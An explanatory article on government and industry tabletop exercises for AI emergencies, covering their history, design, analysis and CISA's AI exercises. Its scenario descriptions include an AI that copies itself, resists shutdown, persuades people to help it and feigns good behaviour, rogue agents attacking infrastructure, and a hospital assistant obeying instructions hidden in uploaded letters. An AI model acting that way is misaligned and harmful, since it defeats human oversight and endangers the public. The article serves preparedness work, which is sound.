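# Tabletop exercises and simulated AI emergencies: how governments rehearse their response, and what the rehearsals show

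## What is a tabletop exercise, and what is an AI emergency?

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people take assigned roles and talk through their response to an invented crisis as it unfolds, without carrying out any of the actions they discuss. Emergency planners use the format for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks, and in the past few years governments, research institutes and AI companies have also used it for emergencies that artificial intelligence might cause or make worse.

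A session usually lasts between a few hours and a few days, according to *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024). The facilitator, who can run the session with just pen and paper, gives the players injects, which are prewritten messages, made to look like e-mails or news articles, that move the story forward. For example, a company might gather its security chief, lawyer and press officer to rehearse a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock its computers and demand payment. Once they settle on a plan, the facilitator might give them an e-mail from a journalist who has heard that customer data leaked. Organisers deliberately overload the players with information, as a real emergency would.

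The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) groups tabletops with seminars, workshops and games as discussion-based exercises. The other category in FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* is operations-based exercises, in which people carry out at least part of the response. A drill practises one task in one organisation. CalHospitalPrepare, a California hospital-preparedness site, gives the example of a fire department practising its decontamination routine. In a functional exercise, managers work in real time while simulators feed them events, but no field crews take part. A county emergency centre could spend a morning responding to a simulated flood this way, ordering evacuations without contacting any bus drivers. A full-scale exercise includes the crews. Fire Engineering's *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* describes a hypothetical one that uses a smoke machine to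 simulate an ammonia leak from a delivery truck. FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* shows that planning and training time increase along this range, which is a good practical reason to begin with a tabletop.

A wargame is a simulation of conflict in which the players' decisions change what happens next. In the first of Peter Perla's definitions collected by the Naval Postgraduate School in California, the players are on opposing sides. By 2007 he had dropped the opposing sides but kept the core idea that no actual forces operate and that events and the players' decisions affect each other. Wargames can also cover subjects other than war. In the German armed forces' wargaming handbook, General Carsten Breuer recalls that he and his staff used the Prussian wargame method to think through the next wave of infections when he headed the federal government's coronavirus crisis team.

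Organisations use these labels more loosely than the manuals define them. OSRL, an oil-spill response organisation, compared the terms used by several guidance bodies and found that they mostly agreed, but the British Cabinet Office's training college uses "simulation" for what FEMA calls a "functional exercise". RAND, the American research organisation behind many of the published AI exercises, has called the same sessions both "exercises" and "games".

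### What an exercise is for

The traditional purpose of a tabletop exercise is to practise an existing plan. A British planners' guide, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published among its evidence, requires planners to write the plan, train staff in their roles, hold the exercise, amend the plan and start again, in that order. Exercises reveal gaps as a by-product. When an inject arrives and the players look for the authority or procedure that covers it, sometimes there isn't one, or two agencies each believe that the other has it.

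Exploring a problem for which nobody has a plan is different from testing a plan, although the two kinds of exercise can look the same. For new risks, and for unlikely ones with severe consequences, the UK government's *Exercising Best Practice* recommends a variant called a stress test, which is more adversarial and more tightly facilitated than an ordinary tabletop. Most of the AI exercises in the published literature are exploratory. For example, the Canadian think tank CIGI held a full-day scenarios exercise with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, and CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents the findings as preliminary and as a starting point for more detailed planning. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), an account of four runs of a RAND exercise, argues that games suit problems whose important factors, and the relations between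 them, are still unknown, because the players' arguments bring those factors to light. But an exploratory exercise has no standard that the players can fail to meet. If they conclude that the government lacks a plan, they only confirm what the organisers knew when they chose the format.

Exercises also build relationships. The UK government values tabletops for bringing several agencies together, and for AI, the useful relationships are often between officials and company staff.

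Tabletops can also persuade. FEMA lists "changes in perceptions" among their aims, and the effect can be strong. RAND ran a series of exercises on computer attacks in 1995, and *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports that participants almost invariably came out thinking the threat graver than when they went in. They might simply have learned something. But the scenario assumed a serious attack, and spending several hours on a vivid premise would probably raise anyone's concern. The same caution applies to AI exercises. Smith and colleagues funded their work partly with gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund work on catastrophic AI risk, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. There is nothing improper in an exercise that alarms people about something alarming, but the officials'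 new worry is weak evidence about how likely the emergency is.

### Three kinds of AI emergency

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, treat an AI emergency as a time-sensitive, AI-related threat to national security. They work through three cases: a foreign state steals a powerful model and uses it for cyberattacks, users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons, and an AI system escapes human control. Official documents cover similar threats. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious disease. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the country's safety framework covers both weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and they set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties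 or billions of dollars of damage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds a fourth category, harmful manipulation of human behaviour.

**Cyberattack on or by means of AI.** Attackers may use a model to attack other targets, or they may go after the AI itself. Their main target would be its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In exercises that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran for senior officials, criminals exploited a fictional state-backed model called FlowGPT on a large scale (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the first days of an attack, a government would have to decide whether it faced a national crisis or an incident its cyber agency could handle, find out who was attacking, press the developer to cut the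 attackers off, and protect power, water and hospitals. The developer can't cut them off if it has published the model's weights for anyone to download. The organisers introduced an open-weight model of this kind in the second half of the session.

**AI help in making a biological weapon.** Wasil and colleagues imagine users who find a way past a public model's safeguards. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the report by Smith and colleagues, describes ten exercises in which 119 participants faced an AI-generated virus that someone released by accident and that caused a pandemic. Most of the work in the first days would be the same as in any outbreak, with responders identifying the pathogen, isolating the sick, and starting on tests and treatments. Because AI was involved, there would also need to be a second investigation at the same time, into which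 model helped, who used it, and whether anyone else could still do the same.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines **loss of control** as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Wasil and colleagues describe in detail how this might happen. A company under competitive pressure hands much of its AI research to a new model that speeds the work up about tenfold, compared with two or three times for the previous generation. The model becomes able to copy itself, resist shutdown and persuade people to help it. By then the staff cannot tell whether its good behaviour is genuine. Somebody would have to declare an emergency before the government responded, and Somani and colleagues found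 no clear threshold for doing so. The government would then have to find out where the system was running and isolate and shut down the machines it had compromised, while keeping essential services and government communications working.

The categories overlap. Smith and colleagues describe an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which a huge cyberattack of unknown origin hits the United States. The players don't learn until about a week later in the story that uncontrolled AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) are behind it.

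### Why these emergencies are hard to rehearse

The players in Robot Insurgency did not know who the attacker was, and they wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Governments manage crises largely by signalling to opponents who have something to lose, and they can threaten or bargain with China. The agents in the scenario had no known motives. An exercise designer therefore has to invent how such an opponent would behave, without being able to consult officials or historians who have dealt with one.

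The shortage of precedents also affects the rest of the script. Someone writing a flood exercise can use past floods to estimate how fast the water will rise. Wasil and colleagues instead base their scenarios on five stated assumptions, including that AI could rapidly accelerate AI research and that developers may be unable to control the goals of their systems. They concede that some of the threats would be considerably less likely if all five assumptions were false, but argue that a plausible threat deserves preparation before anyone is certain of it. That seems right, but it is an argument for rehearsing several dissimilar scenarios, since a government that practises only one will be preparing for an emergency that may never come in that form.

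Speed is also hard to rehearse in a tabletop. In the European exercises, players found that international negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, research accelerates faster than its overseers can follow. A facilitator can say that events are moving fast, but the players still sit and discuss them. Testing whether a real duty officer could get the right people on the phone within the hour requires a functional exercise.

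Finally, the people who understand the systems mostly work for the companies that build them. The players in Smith and colleagues' exercise doubted that the US government could analyse a hostile model quickly without help from AI laboratories. The European officials had to rely on what the developer of FlowGPT chose to tell them, and the developer had reasons to play down the danger. If no company staff take part, the organisers have to make up the company's answers. If the facilitator then plays a cooperative developer, the exercise skips one of the hardest parts of the problem.

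### From nuclear war games to "The Day After"

In the mid-1950s, two groups at RAND tried to rehearse nuclear war, a catastrophe without precedent. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history drawn from RAND's archives, compares their rival "Cold War Games". One group, the mathematicians, wanted a game that could be replicated. Their players jointly managed nineteen countries with five-commodity economies, and a table fixed the effect of a hydrogen bomb in advance. In the basic case, the target lost half its capital and 30% of its population. Players repeatedly used nuclear weapons in this game. In one round, the superpowers opened with hydrogen bombs, and a synthetic Middle East then occupied them both.

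RAND's social scientists thought this ridiculous and built their own version, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Regional specialists played the governments they knew. Instead of fixed rules, the game had referees, who could leak a team's secret moves to its opponents, and a "Committee on Nature", which introduced events no government controls, such as famines, technical breakthroughs and the deaths of important people. Exercises today use injects for much the same purpose. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds, and one participant remembered a "sense of crushing responsibility". According to the history, the players held back because the game's realism engaged their emotions. That may be right, but the two games also had different players, rules and roles, and the surviving record does not explain why the mathematicians' players were so quick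 to bomb.

The social scientists' game was the one that spread. By 1958 the State Department was considering it for training diplomats, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a long series of games descended from it.

The AI exercises inherit their format from a RAND project on the spread of nuclear weapons, carried out for the US Air Force after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes how the researchers gave every group the same crisis, with no live opponent, so that they could compare the players' choices. They rejected two-sided games, with one team as the United States and another as a new nuclear power, because each game might run differently. They also ruled out a literature review, which would have reached only people who publish; interviews, which would have taken too long; and a questionnaire, whose results would have depended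 on its wording and suggested more precision than the researchers could claim. Teams of six to twelve acted as advisers to the President and wrote him a memo at each of three steps. The first step was "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear status quo, and the second was "the day after" a weapon had gone off. The last was "the day before", set months or years earlier, when the teams had to say what policy would have made the crisis less likely or less damaging. More than 200 people took part across four scenarios.

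The designers gained comparability but lost one kind of realism, because no adversary in the room reacts to what the players do. That was a sensible trade for Millot and colleagues, who wanted to survey how Washington might think. The loss matters more if the aim is to learn whether a response would work.

Molander and Wilson then helped to apply the method to computer warfare. In 1995, RAND ran an exercise six times in five months, in which national security officials and people from telecommunications and information-systems firms responded to a simulated crisis between Iran and the United States over Saudi Arabia. The players' complaints would sound familiar at an AI exercise now. They said they might not know that an attack was under way or who was behind it, and they wanted someone in the Executive Office of the President to take charge.

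Smith and colleagues say the Day After method inspired RAND's AI sessions, in which participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a crisis. By October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios within a year, and the total is now in the hundreds, according to the web page of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Shamir and colleagues used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where fifteen to twenty senior officials played the cabinet at each session.

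## How is an AI crisis exercise designed, run and analysed?

RAND's Day After AGI exercise takes two hours, and the players need no preparation. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a contested term for AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) Ten to 16 people act as the Principals Committee, and the facilitator chairs their meeting as National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they work out what to advise the President. In a second briefing the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they discuss their advice again while a notetaker records what they say. RAND describes the games as "portable, time-efficient tools", and it has been able to run hundreds of them largely because they are short. Other organisers have made different choices at almost every step.

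### The question

Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, asks clients why they want a tabletop exercise. He told Billy Hurley of the trade publication IT Brew that a good reason is a weakness, such as the lack of a strong plan for communicating in a crisis. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, warned Hurley that people who run an exercise just because they heard it was a good idea end up playing a role-playing game. Once the reason is clear, Foard sets measurable objectives that depend on the audience. Technical staff might practise their documented procedures while an observer notes every point at which they improvise, and executives might have to decide whether to pay a ransom.

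RAND started from a much broader question. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to evolve mainly through crises, because its effects are too uncertain for the government to legislate for them all in advance. So they wanted to know what players would try to find out in a crisis, which capabilities they would wish they had, and which playbooks (plans made in advance for who does what) needed writing. Donohue's complaint is partly fair for a question this open, but a government has to write a playbook before it can test it.

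The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has used an exploratory exercise to prepare for one that tested a plan. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises on security incidents involving AI. Both explored how companies and agencies would share information, and in the second, AI companies and infrastructure operators also tried out a draft playbook. Exploring the problem before testing a draft is a sensible order for any government that is starting without a plan.

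### The scenario

In the first turn of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, attackers take over vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. The designers do not reveal until the second turn that uncontrolled AI agents caused the attacks.

Hiding the cause has two advantages. The players must advise the President before they know whom to blame, so the designers learn which steps they would take in any case. Smith and colleagues call these no-regret responses. The same players advise again after the reveal, so the designers can compare each group's advice before and after. But every group received the ambiguous version first, so its later advice reflects an hour of earlier argument as well as the new information. To separate the two effects, RAND would have to tell some groups the cause at the outset.

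An exercise saves time if the players know the cause of the incident, which matters more in a shorter game. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for the US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play called HAIWIRE. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) outlines one of its scenarios, in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector that people are using to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The players don't have to spend twenty minutes working out whether China was responsible, and can go straight to deciding what to do with a tool they no longer trust.

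Some designers add uncertainty as the session proceeds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington that opened with unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had achieved AGI. This is probably more realistic than a single clear surprise, but it makes the session harder to learn from, because nobody can tell afterwards which complications changed the players' minds.

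RAND sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead because AI is improving quickly, and it tells players to assume that politics, diplomacy and technical vulnerabilities are otherwise much as they are today. Players can then rely on what they know about real laws and agencies, and the facilitator doesn't have to explain an imagined future at length. But such scenarios go out of date. Robot Insurgency, for example, is set in late 2025 or early 2026, so anyone running it again has to rewrite the background.

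Designers of ordinary cyber exercises can base their scenarios on real attackers. John Higginson of Palo Alto Networks told Hurley that his team copies the methods of groups active in the client's region and industry. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the record of past failures, which bears little resemblance to Robot Insurgency. Brennen describes an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's agents, so the proportion may well have changed. Even so, an exercise programme in which every crisis involves an attacker would leave out the most common kind of failure on record.

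Organisers also have to decide whether to publish the scenario. CISA has put the one from its first AI exercise on its website, so a company or a foreign government can run it without designing its own, but future players might have read it. In most of the published exercises that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed, the players did not know the scenario beforehand, and an exercise built on a surprise works only once per player. Smith and colleagues published a synopsis of Robot Insurgency that includes the reveal, so RAND would have the same problem if it reused the scenario with people who read its reports.

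### The players

For Robot Insurgency, RAND first invited officials whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy. It then invited officials from agencies with national security duties that AGI might affect, and finally people whom invitees and RAND's own experts recommended, or who had shown an interest in AI. This is a practical way to recruit participants, but it probably selects for officials who already think the subject is important.

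The resulting groups differed greatly. "Principals" in the table are current or former senior officials of the kind who sit on the committee or just below it.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government principals, current or former | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Government staff, current or former | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
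| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Of the 50 players, 17 had worked in government, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run. In the third run, junior analysts made up three-quarters of the cabinet.

The argument for using serving officials as players is that they know what their departments can do and how long it takes, and they can use what they learn when they have to respond to a real emergency. Analysts are much easier to schedule, and RAND needed at least ten players per session. Smith and colleagues also wanted varied backgrounds because so little is known about AGI's effects. That is a good reason if the aim is to collect ideas, but a worse one if the aim is to find out what the government would do, since an analyst playing the Treasury Secretary has to guess at the Treasury's powers. RAND asks only for "light roleplay", in which players represent the interests of the post without imitating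 anyone who has held it.

Smith and colleagues list officials, RAND staff, academics and think-tank researchers among the people they invited, but nobody from an AI company. CISA's first AI exercise, by contrast, brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, for four hours. Company representatives could speak for their own companies, but 50 people in one conversation would have less than five minutes each, compared with about nine minutes for each of 13 players in two hours. Organisers usually deal with this by splitting players into smaller groups. CIGI, for example, used facilitated breakout groups in its day-long exercise with the Canadian government.

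Designers also have to decide who, if anyone, plays the AI. In Robot Insurgency nobody does. The rogue agents never communicate, and the expert who briefs the players reports what the agents have done. Free-play games based on *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of very fast AI progress, assign the role to a player. Ω Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* has roles for the US government, an AI company's leadership and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. This gives the other players an opponent who reacts, but the AI's behaviour reflects only what one participant imagines an AI would want.

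### The injects and the turns

Most organisers write the whole story in advance. Vykopal and colleagues found eight papers that described the format in enough detail, and seven of those described a fixed series of injects. RAND also fixes its scenario so that the groups' answers can be compared. By the second turn, the agents have spread around the world whatever the group advised in the first.

In free play, the players' choices decide what happens next, and someone has to judge the results. At Ω Labs this is the facilitator, called "Reality", who rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of the story. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, an account of a similar game, presents the game as a way to explore outcomes beyond the forecast's two endings. The results depend heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about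 AI, because "Reality" decides how quickly the technology advances and whether a safety measure succeeds.

*Intelligence Rising*, a long-running game from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, began in 2018 as a freeform role-play. Players could try anything, each turn covered two years, and an expert facilitator narrated the results. The designers later set rules for the actors, their powers and resources, the available research, and how the game resolves actions and generates random events. This made sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully, and reduced the expertise facilitators needed. Rules are therefore better for comparing sessions, while free play suits organisers who don't yet know which actions matter.

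In a scripted game, an inject should force a decision that bears on the question the exercise is meant to answer. Betsy Soehren Jones, who runs exercises for energy companies, told Hurley that her injects range from a chief information officer stuck in an elevator to a cyberattack that coincides with a storm. The elevator inject tests whether anyone else has the authority to act. Some injects only add noise, and a few of these are useful because real responders also have to ignore irrelevant information.

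Poor facilitation can spoil a good script. CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) advises facilitators to speak with competence without dominating the conversation, and to keep "strong personalities" under control. It forbids the evaluators, who take the notes, from prompting players or answering their questions. One study that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed divided facilitators' mistakes into errors of commission, such as interfering with a group that was managing well, and errors of omission, such as leaving a stuck group alone. The facilitator has even more influence in RAND's game, because they play the National Security Advisor, who decides what the group discusses next.

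Organisers must also decide whether to use real equipment or only discussion. Large cyber exercises such as NATO's Locked Shields and the European Union's Cyber Europe combine the two, with some teams defending simulated networks while others practise decisions and communication. This costs far more than a meeting, and few organisations have a copy of their AI systems that they would let an exercise team break. But Foard pointed out to Hurley that the systems people use to coordinate during an incident may be unavailable. Players sitting around a table never notice the loss, which matters particularly in an AI crisis. A cheap compromise is to keep the discussion and make one part real, for example by having someone dial the emergency number in the plan.

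### The notes and the after-action report

CISA tells its evaluators to record who made each decision, what they decided, what triggered it, how they reached it and what resulted. As soon as the exercise ends, the players hold a hot wash, a short discussion of what went well and what was missing. The facilitators and evaluators then hold their own meeting, where each person names three strengths and three weaknesses.

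Evaluators then list every point where the players departed from existing procedures and look for the root cause. If nobody informed the hospitals, the contact list might have been out of date, the plan might have given the job to an office that has since closed, or the players might never have read the plan. Each of these causes needs a different correction. The after-action report describes what happened and why, and an attached improvement plan assigns each correction to someone with a deadline. CISA recommends the template from the federal manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). FEMA treats the corrections as part of the exercise cycle.

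RAND has no plan to compare against, so it sorts its notes under three headings. A *key issue* is a judgement that the group's advice depended on, a *capability* is something the players wanted to have, and a *playbook* is a plan they wanted to exist already. The same worry can appear under all three. Players in Robot Insurgency asked whether the government could shut down particular robots and control systems without shutting down all of them. Smith and colleagues recorded this question as a key issue. They listed the power to carry out a targeted shutdown as a capability, and a plan for doing so without catastrophic effects on residents as a playbook. Analysts who had watched the sessions then compared the notes from all four runs.

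This method turns a rambling conversation into something a policymaker can use, but it depends on interpretation. Notetakers record what players ask for and what their discussion implies they need, and Smith and colleagues describe no check that two analysts would sort the same notes in the same way. Such a check isn't hard. Vykopal and colleagues did one for their review, in which two of them screened 140 papers separately and reached an agreement score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Another problem is that the Robot Insurgency report lists seven capabilities and five playbooks, but no player had to give up one to get another. Giving each group a fixed budget to spend in the last ten minutes would have shown which ones they valued most.

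Weak measurement is common in this field. Only three of the 14 papers in Vykopal and colleagues' review dealt with assessing participants. Six evaluated the exercise itself, but none of these reported a specific research method. In the most systematic of the 14, observers scored timeliness, accuracy, relevance, completeness and cost-effectiveness at each stage of a decision, against behaviour the designers had defined before the exercise.

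### A worked example

A hypothetical country of ten million people has a housing-benefit agency that uses an AI agent. The agent reads applications, requests missing documents and approves payments of up to €2,000 without a human signature. A local supplier installed the agent, which runs on a foreign developer's model. The government has an incident plan but has never tested it, and wants to know who can stop the agent and how the agency would pay people afterwards.

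Twelve players are enough: the minister, the head of the benefits agency, its operations manager, the government's chief information officer, a duty officer from the national cyber agency, the data-protection regulator, a finance ministry official, a government lawyer, a press officer, a city housing official, an engineer from the supplier and someone from the model's developer. As many players as possible should hold the same job in real life. The cabinet secretary's deputy facilitates, and two people take notes.

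| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The facilitator explains the rules and the agent's normal work. |
| 10–35 | Inject 1, Monday 08:40. The agent approved 1,900 payments overnight, against the usual 400, and many files lack a tenancy agreement. The supplier updated the software on Friday. |
| 35–60 | Inject 2, Monday 10:15. The agency has withdrawn the agent's access to payments, on the group's order or its manager's own initiative, but 40 more have gone out under a staff member's login. A journalist asks whether hackers are responsible. |
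| 60–95 | Inject 3, Tuesday 07:00. The agent is off. Rent support for 30,000 households is due on Thursday, and 25 staff can each process 60 claims a day by hand. The supplier offers to restore last month's version, which would erase the logs. |
| 95–120 | Hot wash. |

Each inject corresponds to a decision that Brennen's guidebook says an organisation should settle before it deploys an AI system. The 08:40 message raises what she calls "surveillance vs. interdiction": the agency can watch the agent for another hour and learn more, or stop it and perhaps never find out what went wrong. The second inject works whichever option the group chose, so the facilitator doesn't have to improvise. It leaves the cause open, since a faulty update, a fraudster and an agent working around its restrictions would all fit. In the third, staff can process only 4,500 claims by Thursday night, so the players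 have to decide whether to pay the other 25,500 households without checking them, and someone has to sign for that decision. Brennen notes that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and the exercise would show whether the group has the short-term containment plan she recommends for that period.

Before the discussion of each inject, every player writes down the likeliest cause and the action they would take. This takes a minute, and it preserves what people thought before the minister spoke. The notetakers then record:

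- the minute at which someone orders the agent to stop, who gives the order, the legal power they cite and whether anyone disputes it
- whether that person is the one named in the plan
- whether the group saves the logs before it accepts the supplier's offer
- whether anyone asks if other public services use the same agent
- how many households the group's solution would pay by Thursday, and who approves it.

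At minute 45, the duty officer calls the supplier's real emergency number, which the supplier's managers have agreed to in advance. A notetaker times how long it takes to reach someone who can switch off the agent.

### How much do a few runs prove?

Suppose the government repeats this exercise with four groups, and in all four nobody can say who has the authority to stop the agent. Four groups are too few to show that nearly every group of officials would fail in the same way.

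If each group fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all four fail is p⁴. The 95% lower bound on p is the value at which p⁴ equals 0.05, which is 0.05 to the power 1/4, or about 47%. If p were lower, four failures out of four would happen less than 5% of the time. Four failures out of four are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of one in two. By the same reasoning, if none of the four groups thinks to save the logs, up to 53% of all such groups might still do so.

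RAND's published scenarios show how the bound improves with repetition. Players went through Robot Insurgency four times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) analyses a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI just as an American company claims to have got there. According to Girven, it was run six times. Shenk and colleagues ran their pandemic scenario ten times.

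| Runs | Lowest true frequency if it happened in every run | Highest true frequency if it never happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Robot Insurgency) | 47% | 53% |
| 6 (Two Moonshots) | 61% | 39% |
| 10 (Viral Uplift) | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

Results that differ between runs are even less informative. Players chose to discuss how the public would react in two of the four Robot Insurgency sessions. The usual 95% confidence interval for that proportion is about 7% to 93%, so the result is consistent with almost any underlying rate.

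These figures rest on assumptions that favour the organisers. The runs must be independent, not made alike by a shared facilitator or gossip between players. If four runs were so similar that they amounted to two, the lower bound would fall to 22%. The scenario must also stay the same, but Smith and colleagues made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion. Finally, the players must be comparable to one another and to the people the claim is about. Only the fourth run of Robot Insurgency consisted entirely of current or former officials, so a claim about officials as a group arguably rests on one run, for which the lower bound is 5%.

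Having more players doesn't help much either, because people in the same room persuade each other, so for most purposes each session counts as one observation. Girven's total of more than 1,400 player hours came from 52 sessions across nine scenarios, or about six sessions for each. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. An outcome seen in all 43 games would give a lower bound of 93% on its frequency, but the paper relies on the facilitators' experience of recurring patterns, and the game has gone through several versions since 2018.

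The calculation also assumes that the organisers chose what to count beforehand. Analysts who search the notes for anything that came up every time will find something. If there are 32 topics, each of which half of all groups would raise, on average two will come up in all four runs by luck. The script can also produce unanimity. Every Robot Insurgency group debated who was behind the attack, but the scenario invited them to, so their conclusions are more informative than the fact that they discussed it.

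Comparing groups makes better use of a small number of sessions. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players could be given the ability to trace the attack quickly, to see whether it helps. Suppose RAND gave this ability to four of eight similar groups, chosen at random, and all four groups without it recommended military action against China while none of the others did. There are 70 ways to split eight groups into two fours, and only one puts every group that recommended military action on the side without the ability. If the ability made no difference, chance would therefore produce this result one time in 70, or 1.4%. If one of the groups with the ability had also recommended military action, the figure would rise to about 7%. Eight sessions can detect a very large effect, but not a moderate one.

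## Which AI emergencies have governments and AI companies rehearsed?

### CISA's exercises and its playbook

In June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. The agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which makes plans with industry, led the session. CISA names 13 companies among the participants. Four of them (Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence) sold security for AI systems, and others, such as Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, supplied the computing that AI runs on. OpenAI was the only one known mainly for developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. CISA says other leading technology firms also attended, so OpenAI's rivals may have been there too. Government participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense.

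The exercise simulated an attack on an AI system, which Sandy Reback of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part, called "the compromise of a critical AI system". Clayton Romans, the collaborative's associate director, said that it explored the "threats we are seeing now", as Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reported. The session had three modules, according to FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*, and the players concentrated on understanding such incidents and working out what to tell one another.

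Romans told Axios that CISA learned whom to contact at the companies, and the companies learned whom to contact in government. He told FedScoop that he also wanted new and experienced AI companies to use the same vocabulary. A shared vocabulary is probably important. If a user tricks a chatbot into revealing private data, a chatbot company might call it a jailbreak, while a cloud provider might not consider it a security incident because nobody broke into a machine. Neither the new contacts nor a shared vocabulary would show how well the group handled the attack.

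CISA tested the draft playbook in the second exercise, held later in 2024 and hosted by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for models. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, so roughly 100 must have attended the second if few people attended both.

CISA published the finished document in January 2025 as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, after previously calling it the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. CISA credited the exercises with refining the text but did not list the changes, which is a pity because another government writing its own playbook would learn most from the passages that participants couldn't follow.

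The playbook explains how AI developers, providers and users can tell CISA about incidents and vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker could exploit), and what CISA may do with the information. For example, if a hospital discovered that its AI assistant obeyed instructions hidden in letters that patients upload, it could report the weakness before anyone exploited it, and CISA could then warn other hospitals that use the same product.

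The hospital doesn't have to report anything, because all sharing under the playbook is voluntary. The argument for this is that companies talk more freely to an agency that isn't collecting evidence against them. The risk is that they will stay quiet about their most embarrassing incidents, which may also be the ones other companies most need to know about. The exercises couldn't settle whether voluntary sharing is better, because the companies taking part had already chosen to cooperate. The playbook also doesn't give anyone the power to stop an AI system, so it would only help with the parts of a response that depend on information.

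Even the contacts made in an exercise go out of date. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (May 2026) quoted an anonymous industry source who said that staff cuts at CISA had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The source thought that the remaining employees also had less freedom to work with industry or coordinate across agencies. This is one person's view, but it concerns what Romans said the first exercise had achieved. CISA would need to repeat the exercise, or at least check the contact details, whenever many of its staff change.

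CISA could also rehearse an AI emergency in Cyber Storm, a much larger exercise that it runs every two years. CISA's *Prepared Together* reports that the ninth edition had over 2,200 participants from 300 organisations, who spent three days responding to attacks on badly configured cloud services. CISA scheduled the tenth for autumn 2026. HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* mentions AI risks among the threats facing the country as the exercise approaches, but the scenario may not involve AI. Adding an AI emergency would take little work. Partway through an ordinary cloud attack, the organisers could reveal that the intruder was an AI agent whose owner had lost control of it, and see whether participants still knew whom to call.

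### False calls to emergency services

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, rehearsed a more local emergency on 30 January 2025. It brought public safety leaders, federal officials and AI experts to an operations centre in Fairfax County, Virginia, that houses several of the area's emergency and transport services. *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes discussions of how AI could delay emergency responses, shut services down for long periods and undermine public trust in first responders. The scenarios used existing AI tools, and the organisers concentrated on threats they expected within 6 to 12 months.

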